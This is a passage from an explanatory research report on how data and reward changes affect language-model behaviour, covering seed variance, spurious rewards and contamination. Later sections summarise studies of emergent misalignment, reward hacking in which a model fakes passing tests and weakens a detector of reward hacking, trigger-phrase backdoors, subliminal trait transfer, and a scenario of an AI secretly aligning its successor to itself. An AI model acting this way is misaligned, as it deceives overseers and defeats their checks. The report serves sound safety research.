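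In the harsher edit, the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term. This changed between 17.3% and 43.7% of the documents and completely stopped the model from learning the target facts. They also reversed the milder edit, moving documents that mentioned both terms of a fact from the next stretch of training into the current one. Accuracy rose on facts that the model would otherwise have learned later, though not to 100%.

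### Why a larger edit is harder to interpret

The harsher edit had the greater effect, but the cause of that effect is less clear. The harsher edit changed 28% to 53% of the tokens in a stretch of training, compared with 1% to 8.5% for the milder edit. Removing every document that mentions Greece, Microsoft or Canada also removes a lot of news, geography and business writing, which changes how often many other words occur. The names themselves also appear less often in training. If the model then fails to answer "Athens", it may not have learned the fact, or it may give a low probability to any name that has been rare in its recent training.

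Nadkarni and colleagues checked for general damage by measuring accuracy on control items, which were all the ParaRel facts outside the target group. Accuracy on them hardly changed, which is good evidence that the edits didn't ruin the model's general ability to answer such questions. But the check has two weaknesses. The control group includes facts that the model had not yet learned, so accuracy on those had little room to fall. And if the harsher edit worked by making names unfamiliar, most of the harm would still fall on the target facts, because the researchers chose the documents by those names.

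In a supplementary experiment on the milder edit, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the matching documents with others that expressed the same kind of relation between different terms, such as another country and its capital. Accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated replacements, so the loss of general material about capitals does not explain the result.

Editing words within documents changes even less of the data. Researchers did this in a study of gender bias that used pairs of sentences mentioning two professions and a pronoun. The sentences in each pair differed only in the pronoun's gender, and the model had to say which profession the pronoun referred to. The researchers selected pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype. They then swapped the gender of stereotype-matching pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This affected 4.5%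 to 12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens. Across three runs per condition, bias fell in both models, for professions with male and with female stereotypes. The documents kept their topics, so a change of topic can't explain the drop. The experiment doesn't show which sentences mattered, because the researchers swapped pronouns whether or not they referred to the profession. The groups were also small for the larger model, with 29 pairs for male stereotypes and 18 for female ones.

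Many exam questions have no obvious pair of terms to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used two search methods to find documents for them. BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the question and answer, and DPR scores it by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents with low-scoring ones. The table gives the mean accuracy of three runs on questions that the model had learned by the chosen checkpoint. Always giving the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

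| Model | Questions | Original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B | OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B | SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the BM25 documents did more harm in every row. This may be because BM25 finds more useful documents. In a sample of matches, GPT-5 labelled a larger share of BM25's as relevant. But the two edits also differed in size. For the 1B model on MMLU, they changed similar numbers of documents, but the BM25 edit changed 17.9% of the tokens and the DPR edit changed 10.9%. Neither method was precise, since GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% of the matched documents, depending on the method and the questions,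 as containing enough information to answer the question. Researchers could also choose the documents by estimating each one's influence on the answer.

### Differences between runs with the same data

In the column for the original data, the repetitions scored between 78% and 90%, even though they began from the same weights and used the same documents in the same order. An exact repetition would have scored 100%, because the researchers selected questions that the model answered correctly at the chosen checkpoint. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise from spreading the computation across many processors. Even with a fixed seed, tiny differences in rounding can grow over hundreds of steps until some answers change.

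Selecting items by their result in one run makes the problem worse, because some of the correct answers were lucky and will not recur. Comparing the edited SciQ runs of the 7B model with the original checkpoint gives a loss of 49 points after the BM25 edit, while comparing them with the repetitions gives a loss of 30. The bias also works in the other direction. When the researchers selected questions the model had not yet learned, repetitions on the original data got 12% to 21% of them right.

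Even the five repeated runs in the fact study understate how much training can vary, because they all started from the same checkpoint and so share the same initial weights and earlier data. They measure the effect of the edit on that particular model. A model with another seed might have learned different facts at that point, or learned the same ones from different documents.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared models with different initial weights. They used ten training runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for the first checkpoint at which each model could complete a repeated string. Some of the smaller models never learned to, although others of the same size did. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, but at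 very different training steps. They tested only one prompt for each task, and note that the timing also varies between prompts of the same kind.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a set of advice columns in the pretraining data makes models flatter their users. The experiment has two arms, meaning groups of runs that receive the same treatment. Five runs include the columns and five replace them with other text, and every run has its own seed. The models trained with the columns flatter on an average of 42% of test questions, compared with 30% for the others, and the standard deviation between runs is 4 points in each arm. The standard error of the difference is

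√(4²/5 + 4²/5) ≈ 2.5 points

Because the developer has to estimate the spread from so few runs, the 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of the usual 1.96. The estimated effect is 12 points, with an interval of about 6 to 18.

More test questions would hardly narrow that interval. If each model answers m questions and flatters on a share p of them, the variance of one run's measured score is

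σ² + p(1 − p)/m

where σ² is the variance between runs and the second term is the error from using a limited number of questions. With 1,000 questions and p around 36%, the second term is about 2.3 in squared percentage points. The total is 4² = 16, so about 13.7 comes from differences between runs. An unlimited supply of questions would remove only the 2.3 and would narrow the interval from 12 ± 5.8 to 12 ± 5.4. Ten runs per arm with the original 1,000 questions would narrow it to 12 ± 3.8.

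With one run per arm and each model tested on 10,000 questions, the error bars on the difference between arms would be only about 1.3 points either way. But given the spread between runs in this example, two runs trained on the same data would differ by more than 1.3 points about four times in five.

Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. With the same spread, a developer needs about eight runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points, and about 29 per arm for a difference of 3 points.

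These calculations assume that the results scatter around one central value, which can be false near the point where models begin to acquire an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final weights with random ones, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one still near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher. The split at 10% also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so right-or-wrong scoring alone did not cause it.

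When runs form two clusters, the mean may not describe any of them. Reporting the share of runs that succeed and how well the successful ones do is more informative, but estimating a share takes many runs. If half of all runs acquire an ability whatever the data, two groups of five runs trained on different data will still differ by at least two successes about a third of the time, an apparent effect of at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues obtained their large samples by randomising only part of each network, so runs trained from scratch may vary by a different amount.

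Baherwani and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. Several abilities tended to appear earlier as a result, but they caution that their four seeds give little statistical power when runs vary so much.

### Several experiments in one training run

Few researchers can afford a separate set of pretraining runs for each question about data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, therefore combined ten experiments in a single run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens and altered 1.8% of them. One experiment added the answers to benchmark questions, another trained the model to reveal its prompt in response to a trigger phrase, and others concerned invented facts, arithmetic problems and the memorisation of text. They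 compared the result with the original OLMo 2 model, which was trained on the same documents in the same order apart from these changes.

This works only if the experiments don't interfere with one another. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Y_i({i}) and Y_i({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

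for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, the outcome of an experiment must be the same, apart from chance, whichever others share the run. The advice columns and the new reward from the first section of this report would fail this condition, since the effect of each depended on the presence of the other.

Checking the definition directly would take a separate run for every combination of experiments, so Bordt and Pawelczyk use a test that takes less compute. They train a checkpoint of the original model for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment, and then measure the outcomes of all ten. They repeat this for each experiment to build a table of how much the data for one experiment changes the outcome of another. A further run with the data from all ten experiments adds a row to the table.

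The researchers first checked whether the test could detect interference by trying it on benchmarks that were likely to affect one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another among the ten, though they consider the test unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorisation.

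This is useful evidence, but a short burst of training can miss interactions that take a whole run to develop. It can also miss small interactions, because a result that is not significant may be imprecise. As further support, Bordt and Pawelczyk point out that five of their experiments reproduced the conclusions of earlier studies. That is a fairly loose check, since interference could remove a third of an experiment's effect without changing its conclusion. Their comparison of general ability is more precise. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the experiments did not touch, the altered model scored 55.15% and the original 55.51%.

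Sharing a training run also leaves each experiment without repetitions. Some experiments contain many comparisons, such as questions whose answers appeared in the training data different numbers of times. Four appearances raised accuracy by about one point and 144 by about 19, and the large number of questions makes that pattern reliable for this model. But an experiment on whether the model learned to reveal its prompt gives only one outcome per run, however many prompts the researchers test. Repeating the experiments takes less compute when they share a run, because each further run repeats all ten.

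Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend the approach for small changes to the data with closely related outcomes, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. The approach would be poorly suited to Nadkarni and colleagues' harsher edit, which replaced up to half the tokens in a stretch of training.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Some questions require a separate pretraining run for each condition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave badly because their pretraining data contains so many descriptions of AI systems behaving badly. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents.

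The unfiltered model was trained on this data unchanged. For the filtered model, the researchers removed most text about AI. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, the AI systems in these documents chose the harmful option in a high-stakes situation, and for the other they chose the acceptable one.

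The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and other online material. The researchers wrote no such documents for the 1,503 scenarios drawn from textbooks, so that they could test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

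| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The clearest comparison is between the last two rows. Both models received about the same amount of synthetic text, with similar situations and styles, and the text differed mainly in what the AI systems in it chose to do. The models' rates differed by 42 points on the article scenarios and 34 on the others. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered data is harder to interpret. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. The lower rates with filtered data could therefore be due to removing hostile portrayals of AI, to removing general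 discussion of AI, or perhaps to the repetition.

Tice and colleagues trained each of these four models only once, and each run took about 20,000 processor-hours. Their error bars cover variation across eight ways of wording and ordering the questions, but not variation between seeds. The two models with synthetic documents also received their data in a new order. The researchers cite work suggesting that training is fairly stable across seeds, but the results for small models are a reason for caution.

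The effect of documents about well-behaved AI is probably too large to be explained by variation between training runs. These documents lowered the rate of harmful choices by 36 and 34 percentage points relative to the unfiltered model, and separately trained models that received such documents only near the end of pretraining also improved. The rise from 45% to 51% after adding documents about badly behaved AI is much less certain. Two runs with the spread in the worked example could easily differ by 6 points, and the rate did not rise on the textbook scenarios. Harmful choices increased more when the researchers added the same kind of document late in training, which gives some support to the idea that such text can do harm.

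All the models then had the same fine-tuning, including training on pairs of better and worse responses. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining now also did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, the effect of pretraining data measured before fine-tuning can be the opposite of its effect in the finished model.

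### From small models to large ones

Repeated training runs are affordable only for small models, so applying their results to large models depends on whether data affects both in the same way. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets. They then checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss on a given test did the same for models with 760 million parameters.

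The losses of models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the large models, correlated highly with the large models' losses on most of the six tests. The correlation could be high even when the small models' answers were no better than guessing, because the loss is sensitive to changes in probability too small to change an answer. The correlation was weaker on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest models, which were trained with 370 times less computation.

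A high correlation means that the datasets rank in roughly the same order for both sizes, but the effects may not be equally large. Halving every difference between datasets at one size would leave the correlation unchanged. Khaddaj and colleagues also compared quite different datasets, such as Wikipedia and other single sources, whereas many causal questions concern a change to 1% of the data. Average loss also changes more smoothly than most of the behaviour developers worry about.

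Other experiments suggest that the size of an effect often changes with the size of the model. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten experiments in models from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, leaked benchmark answers raised scores more in the larger models. Only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to reason through arithmetic problems when these were added to the data, so an experiment on the smallest model would have found no effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, copies of the smaller Qwen model trained on the mixture with 10% MMLU questions split into two clusters, but every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above chance.

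Effects do not always grow with model size. In Nadkarni and colleagues' retrieval study, replacing the documents retrieved by BM25 lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 38 points and the 1B model's by only 14, but on SciQ the smaller model lost more, 42 points against 30. The comparison between sizes is only approximate, because the researchers edited different stretches of training for the two models and tested them on different questions. Tice and colleagues' models are far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and the study leaves open whether 1% of synthetic text would have a similar effect at that scale.

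## Changing rewards and fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning usually take far less computation than pretraining, so researchers can often repeat the whole stage with one thing changed. They still have to decide what to change. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and its score on a mathematics test rises by 29 points. The model may have learned from the information in the reward about which answers were correct. But the training also adjusted the weights many times, gave the model practice with a particular prompt format, and perhaps made its answers less varied. Any of these might raise the score on its own, and comparing the model before and after training measures only their combined effect.

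### What a placebo reward removes

In a drug trial, the comparison group takes a pill without the active ingredient. Similarly, a placebo reward lacks the information thought to matter, while the questions, settings and number of updates are the same as with the real reward.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and a program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response i:

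A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

The training update makes the tokens of a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If a coin toss decides the rewards instead, the updates are about as large, but correct and wrong responses are equally likely to become more probable.

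The coin toss is one end of a scale. In a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a reward by the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, ρ⁺, and the rate at which it rejects correct ones, ρ⁻. If the errors are otherwise random, they multiply the useful signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A perfect reward has J = 1. A reward decided by a fair coin accepts half the wrong answers and rejects half the correct ones, so J = 0, and the model should on average learn nothing about correctness. Intermediate values can do little harm. In an experiment by Ang Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, one model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

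### Random rewards and a 21-point gain

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, with several rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward given for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
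| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| The outcome of a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 |

The gain with correct rewards divides into two parts:

29.1 = 21.4 + 7.7

The model gained 21.4 points when trained with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, and 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards. Using correct rewards therefore added 7.7 points, but without the random-reward run for comparison, a developer would probably have credited them with all 29.1.

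The 7.7-point difference applies only to this model, test and length of training. After 150 updates, Shao and colleagues measured 78.2% with correct rewards and 65.0% with random ones, a difference of 13.2 points. On the 2024 AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the difference was 5.1 points. MATH-500 has only 500 questions, so if the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the 7.7-point difference extends about 5.4 points either way, not counting variation between seeds.

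The model may have learned more from correctness than the 7.7-point difference measures. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code when solving problems, although it can't run the code and has to guess the output. Random rewards made this habit more common throughout training. Correct rewards also made it more common at first, but it then declined as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This improvement may therefore have replaced part of the placebo gain, which subtracting one score from the other can't reveal.

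Spurious rewards (those given by coin toss, for wrong answers or for formatting alone) nearly always failed to improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo. The two OLMo models made significant gains only with correct rewards, so the placebo comparison would lead us to attribute almost all of their improvement to correctness. Shao and colleagues also tried two training methods that other researchers had recommended based largely on results with Qwen, and these methods also often failed on other families.

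The measured gain also depends on the starting score. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reported that a meaningless prompt of placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, substantially lowered this model's score. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning vanished when they used the untrained model's score without the template as the baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several papers, arguing that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt. An artificially low starting score inflates the 21.4- and 29.1-point gains by the same amount, so it does not affect the 7.7-point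 difference between the two trained models.

### Existing habits and the clipping rule

To explain the gain, Shao and colleagues first looked at how often the model wrote code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share containing code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score by 10 points, to about 59.5%, so more frequent code could plausibly explain about half of the 21.4-point gain.

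The model might use code mainly on easier questions, so the correlation alone doesn't establish that code helps. To test this, the researchers made the model begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python. Its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the scores of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, from 36.8% to 15.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, from 41.6% to 22.2%. Using code therefore improves the specialised model's answers, but not those of models that use it badly.

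The researchers also trained the model with rewards it could earn only by avoiding Python. The reward for boxed answers then produced no gain. The reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500 but less well on harder tests. Some habit other than using Python must therefore contribute, and the researchers suggest that less repetition may be one.

Rewarding responses by coin toss can strengthen a habit, even though every response has an average advantage of zero and the updates should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safety rule in GRPO. The algorithm may use a batch of responses for several updates, and it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. Once the ratio of the two leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm ignores updates that would push it further out but still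 applies those that would bring it back. A ratio outside the range therefore tends to move back towards it.

Wu and colleagues give an example of why this favours tokens that are already probable. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to rise above the range, which is impossible. It can be pushed back up after falling below the range, but it can never be pushed down for rising above it. A token that starts at 0.5 can be pushed up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6. Over many updates, the model should become more confident in whatever it already tended to write.

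Shao and colleagues tested this by preventing clipping in three ways, such as allowing only one update per batch. None produced a robust improvement within 650 steps, or the usual rise in code use. But runs without clipping varied greatly between seeds, and some improved a lot by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained the opposite result with the same model and main settings. Over repeated runs, turning clipping off often improved the score, and leaving it on could lower it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful signal.

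The runs without clipping are better evidence than the calculation, because they show that a model can improve when the supposed cause is absent. But the results vary so much between runs that clipping may still make improvement more likely. The calculation compares the typical size of the two parts. With random rewards, the ordinary part points in a different direction each time and averages to zero, so a much smaller push that always favours the same tokens could matter more after hundreds of updates.

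### Leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards help Qwen recall answers it memorised. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for a continuation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problem exactly on LiveMathBench, a newer collection. These results are strong evidence that many MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

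To find out whether leaked questions had raised the scores, the researchers needed a test without any. They wrote a program to generate arithmetic expressions, some needing five steps and others ten, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on 300 others. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, which disappeared with the longer expressions. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse. The researchers conclude that leaked questions caused the gains on MATH-500.

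However, the generated problems also differ from MATH-500 in that they are pure calculation and have long decimal answers, which the model almost never gets exactly right. To make training possible, the researchers replaced the usual reward for correct answers with one that gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards may fail on such problems because the model has no good habit for the rewards to strengthen, whether or not any questions leaked.

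The 2024 and 2025 AIME exams provide a closer match because they have the same form. Given 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems word for word and none of the 2025 ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised the model's score on the 2024 exam by 10.2 points. On the 2025 exam, all the rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, although each exam has only 30 questions and the two may differ in difficulty. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the internal layers involved in recalling memorised answers.

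### The starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. If n of a group's G responses are correct, correct rewards give those responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before division by the standard deviation. The researchers define the damage from random rewards as the amount of this total that is lost, and show that the average damage is also n(G − n)/G. For a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less.

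But the average damage equals the whole signal, so no signal remains, however strong the model is. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 loses as little as one with 14. Chen and colleagues also have a result about which kinds of error make up the damage. The theory helps to explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but it doesn't explain why their scores would rise.

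Their experiments fit the proposal better. A version of Llama trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved with random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less. They present this as evidence that contamination isn't needed. But they also report that both the original Llama and the stronger reasoning model show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the result is a poor test of that claim.

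Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a better one in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B and gave each the same reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems, whose answers the model can't have memorised. The checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage scored 2.5% before this training. Correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. The next checkpoint, which had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data, started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. Random rewards can therefore produce a large placebo gain without leaked test answers.

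Results varied widely around these averages. Four of the eight runs with random rewards at the second checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5%, and they account for the average gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three. A researcher who tried one seed at one checkpoint could therefore have found anything from a large loss to a large gain.

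The later checkpoint also writes more correct responses, so random rewards might simply go to more correct ones. To test this, Mao and colleagues saved responses from each checkpoint, assigned them random rewards once, and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards. They did this 16 times for each combination of checkpoint and set of responses.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Average gain of the earlier checkpoint | Average gain of the later checkpoint |
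|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical training data, so the number of correct responses that happened to receive a reward can't explain the whole difference. Something about the starting weights also mattered. The model-strength explanation could still hold in some form, because the later checkpoint was also better at arithmetic.

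In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the text of each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and write the answer in a set format. In one of 32 runs with random rewards, the model's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. Practice on problems therefore isn't necessary either. The model may be learning to approach a task in a useful way or, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, merely becoming more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

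The emphasis on the best run calls for caution. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, but choosing the best of 32 runs by test score introduces some. The average over all runs avoids this problem and better estimates the effect of random rewards.

In October 2026, Gupta and Joshi still regarded the explanation as open, but the evidence narrows the possibilities. Memorised questions probably contributed to Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but OLMo's gains on new problems must have another source. The starting model clearly matters. The role of clipping is in doubt because direct tests of it have given conflicting results.

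### A correct reward with two possible lessons

Researchers can also keep rewarding correct answers and change which other features predict the reward, instead of removing information with random rewards. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on multiple-choice mathematics questions with and without a link between the correct answer and position A. Both conditions reward every answer accurately. After training without the link, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67% on a test with shuffled answer positions and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the link, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time.

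In the biased training, the model could earn the reward either by working out the correct answer or by choosing an answer by its position, and it learned to use position, which was easier. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept their accuracy under the same training, so the shortcut in the data was not enough by itself to cause the failure. Training accuracy would have been high with either method, so only questions with the correct answer in a different position could show which one the model had learned.

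### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training examples, so changing the reward soon changes the data too. When fine-tuning on a fixed set of texts, researchers can match the training sets more closely by changing one part of each example and keeping every other word the same.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the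 researchers had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

Two control datasets narrow down the cause:

| What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Harmful answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary help with code | Code with hidden flaws | About 20% |
| Ordinary help with code | Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code for a computer security class | The same flawed code | Almost none |

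The secure-code control shows that fine-tuning on thousands of short programs doesn't by itself produce the hostility. The teaching control didn't produce it either, even though the assistant's side of the conversation is the same as in the harmful dataset, so flawed code is not sufficient. In these experiments, the behaviour appeared when the assistant gave flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

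Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the assistant's apparent intention from the examples and generalises it to other contexts. This is plausible, and researchers have since looked for internal features that represent such a character. But the teaching control, in which the user asks for insecure code, changes more than the apparent intention. The request also makes the insecure code easier to predict, so training on these examples should change the model's weights less. This could explain some of the difference in behaviour without any inference about motives. To separate these explanations, researchers could include a control with requests that make the flaws equally predictable but leave the assistant's motive bad.

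The model in the teaching condition may also have learned something harmful that appears only after a similar request. This is a serious possibility because of another experiment, in which the team trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. These models gave hostile answers only when the questions contained the phrase, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

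### Reward hacking with permission

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic asked a related question about reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a working program may make the testing software report success and exit before running any tests. The researchers gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that were vulnerable to them.

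The model learned to reward hack, and at about the same time in training it began to do worse on tests of different behaviour. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the detector in 12% of attempts.

The timing suggests that hacking caused the other behaviour, but both might have followed from a third change in the model. The researchers therefore added a line to the training instructions that presented hacking as acceptable. In one version, the line said that hacking would help them understand their training tasks. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases by the end of training, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Preventing the hacks also prevented most of the misbehaviour. In this setting, hacking contributed to the broader change, but how much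 depended heavily on whether the instructions permitted it.

This contrast is less tightly controlled than the one with insecure code. Betley and colleagues could keep the assistant's text identical, but here the model wrote new responses throughout training. The extra line may have changed how early it hacked, which tricks it used or how it reasoned beforehand. A final hacking rate above 99% in both conditions doesn't show that the two models were trained on similar responses. Researchers could check whether such differences matter by fine-tuning fresh models on one fixed set of hacks with different instructions attached.

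The later tests also didn't include the permission. The model may have learned to associate bad behaviour with that instruction, in which case a similar instruction after training could bring the behaviour back. Because the researchers supplied information about hacks and chose vulnerable tasks, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would lead to the same result.

### Traits passed on through numbers

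Even a dataset with no visible connection to a behaviour can cause it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student was not given the instruction. With GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

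The method also transmitted worse traits. When the teacher was a model made hostile by training on insecure code, the student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The rate was below 1% for students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

To test whether the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls that any model could pick up, Cloud and colleagues paired teachers and students built on different models. The trait generally did not pass between them, although the data was the same. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to the paper, began from the same initial weights.

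A short calculation shows why shared weights could matter. Let θ be the starting weights of both models, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is a small change that produced the trait. The student trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. If J is the matrix that describes how those outputs change with the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

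s = JᵀJd

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

d · s = dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on any inputs, even lists of numbers, therefore moves the student partly in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, or at worst not away from it. If the student starts from different weights, Jd no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

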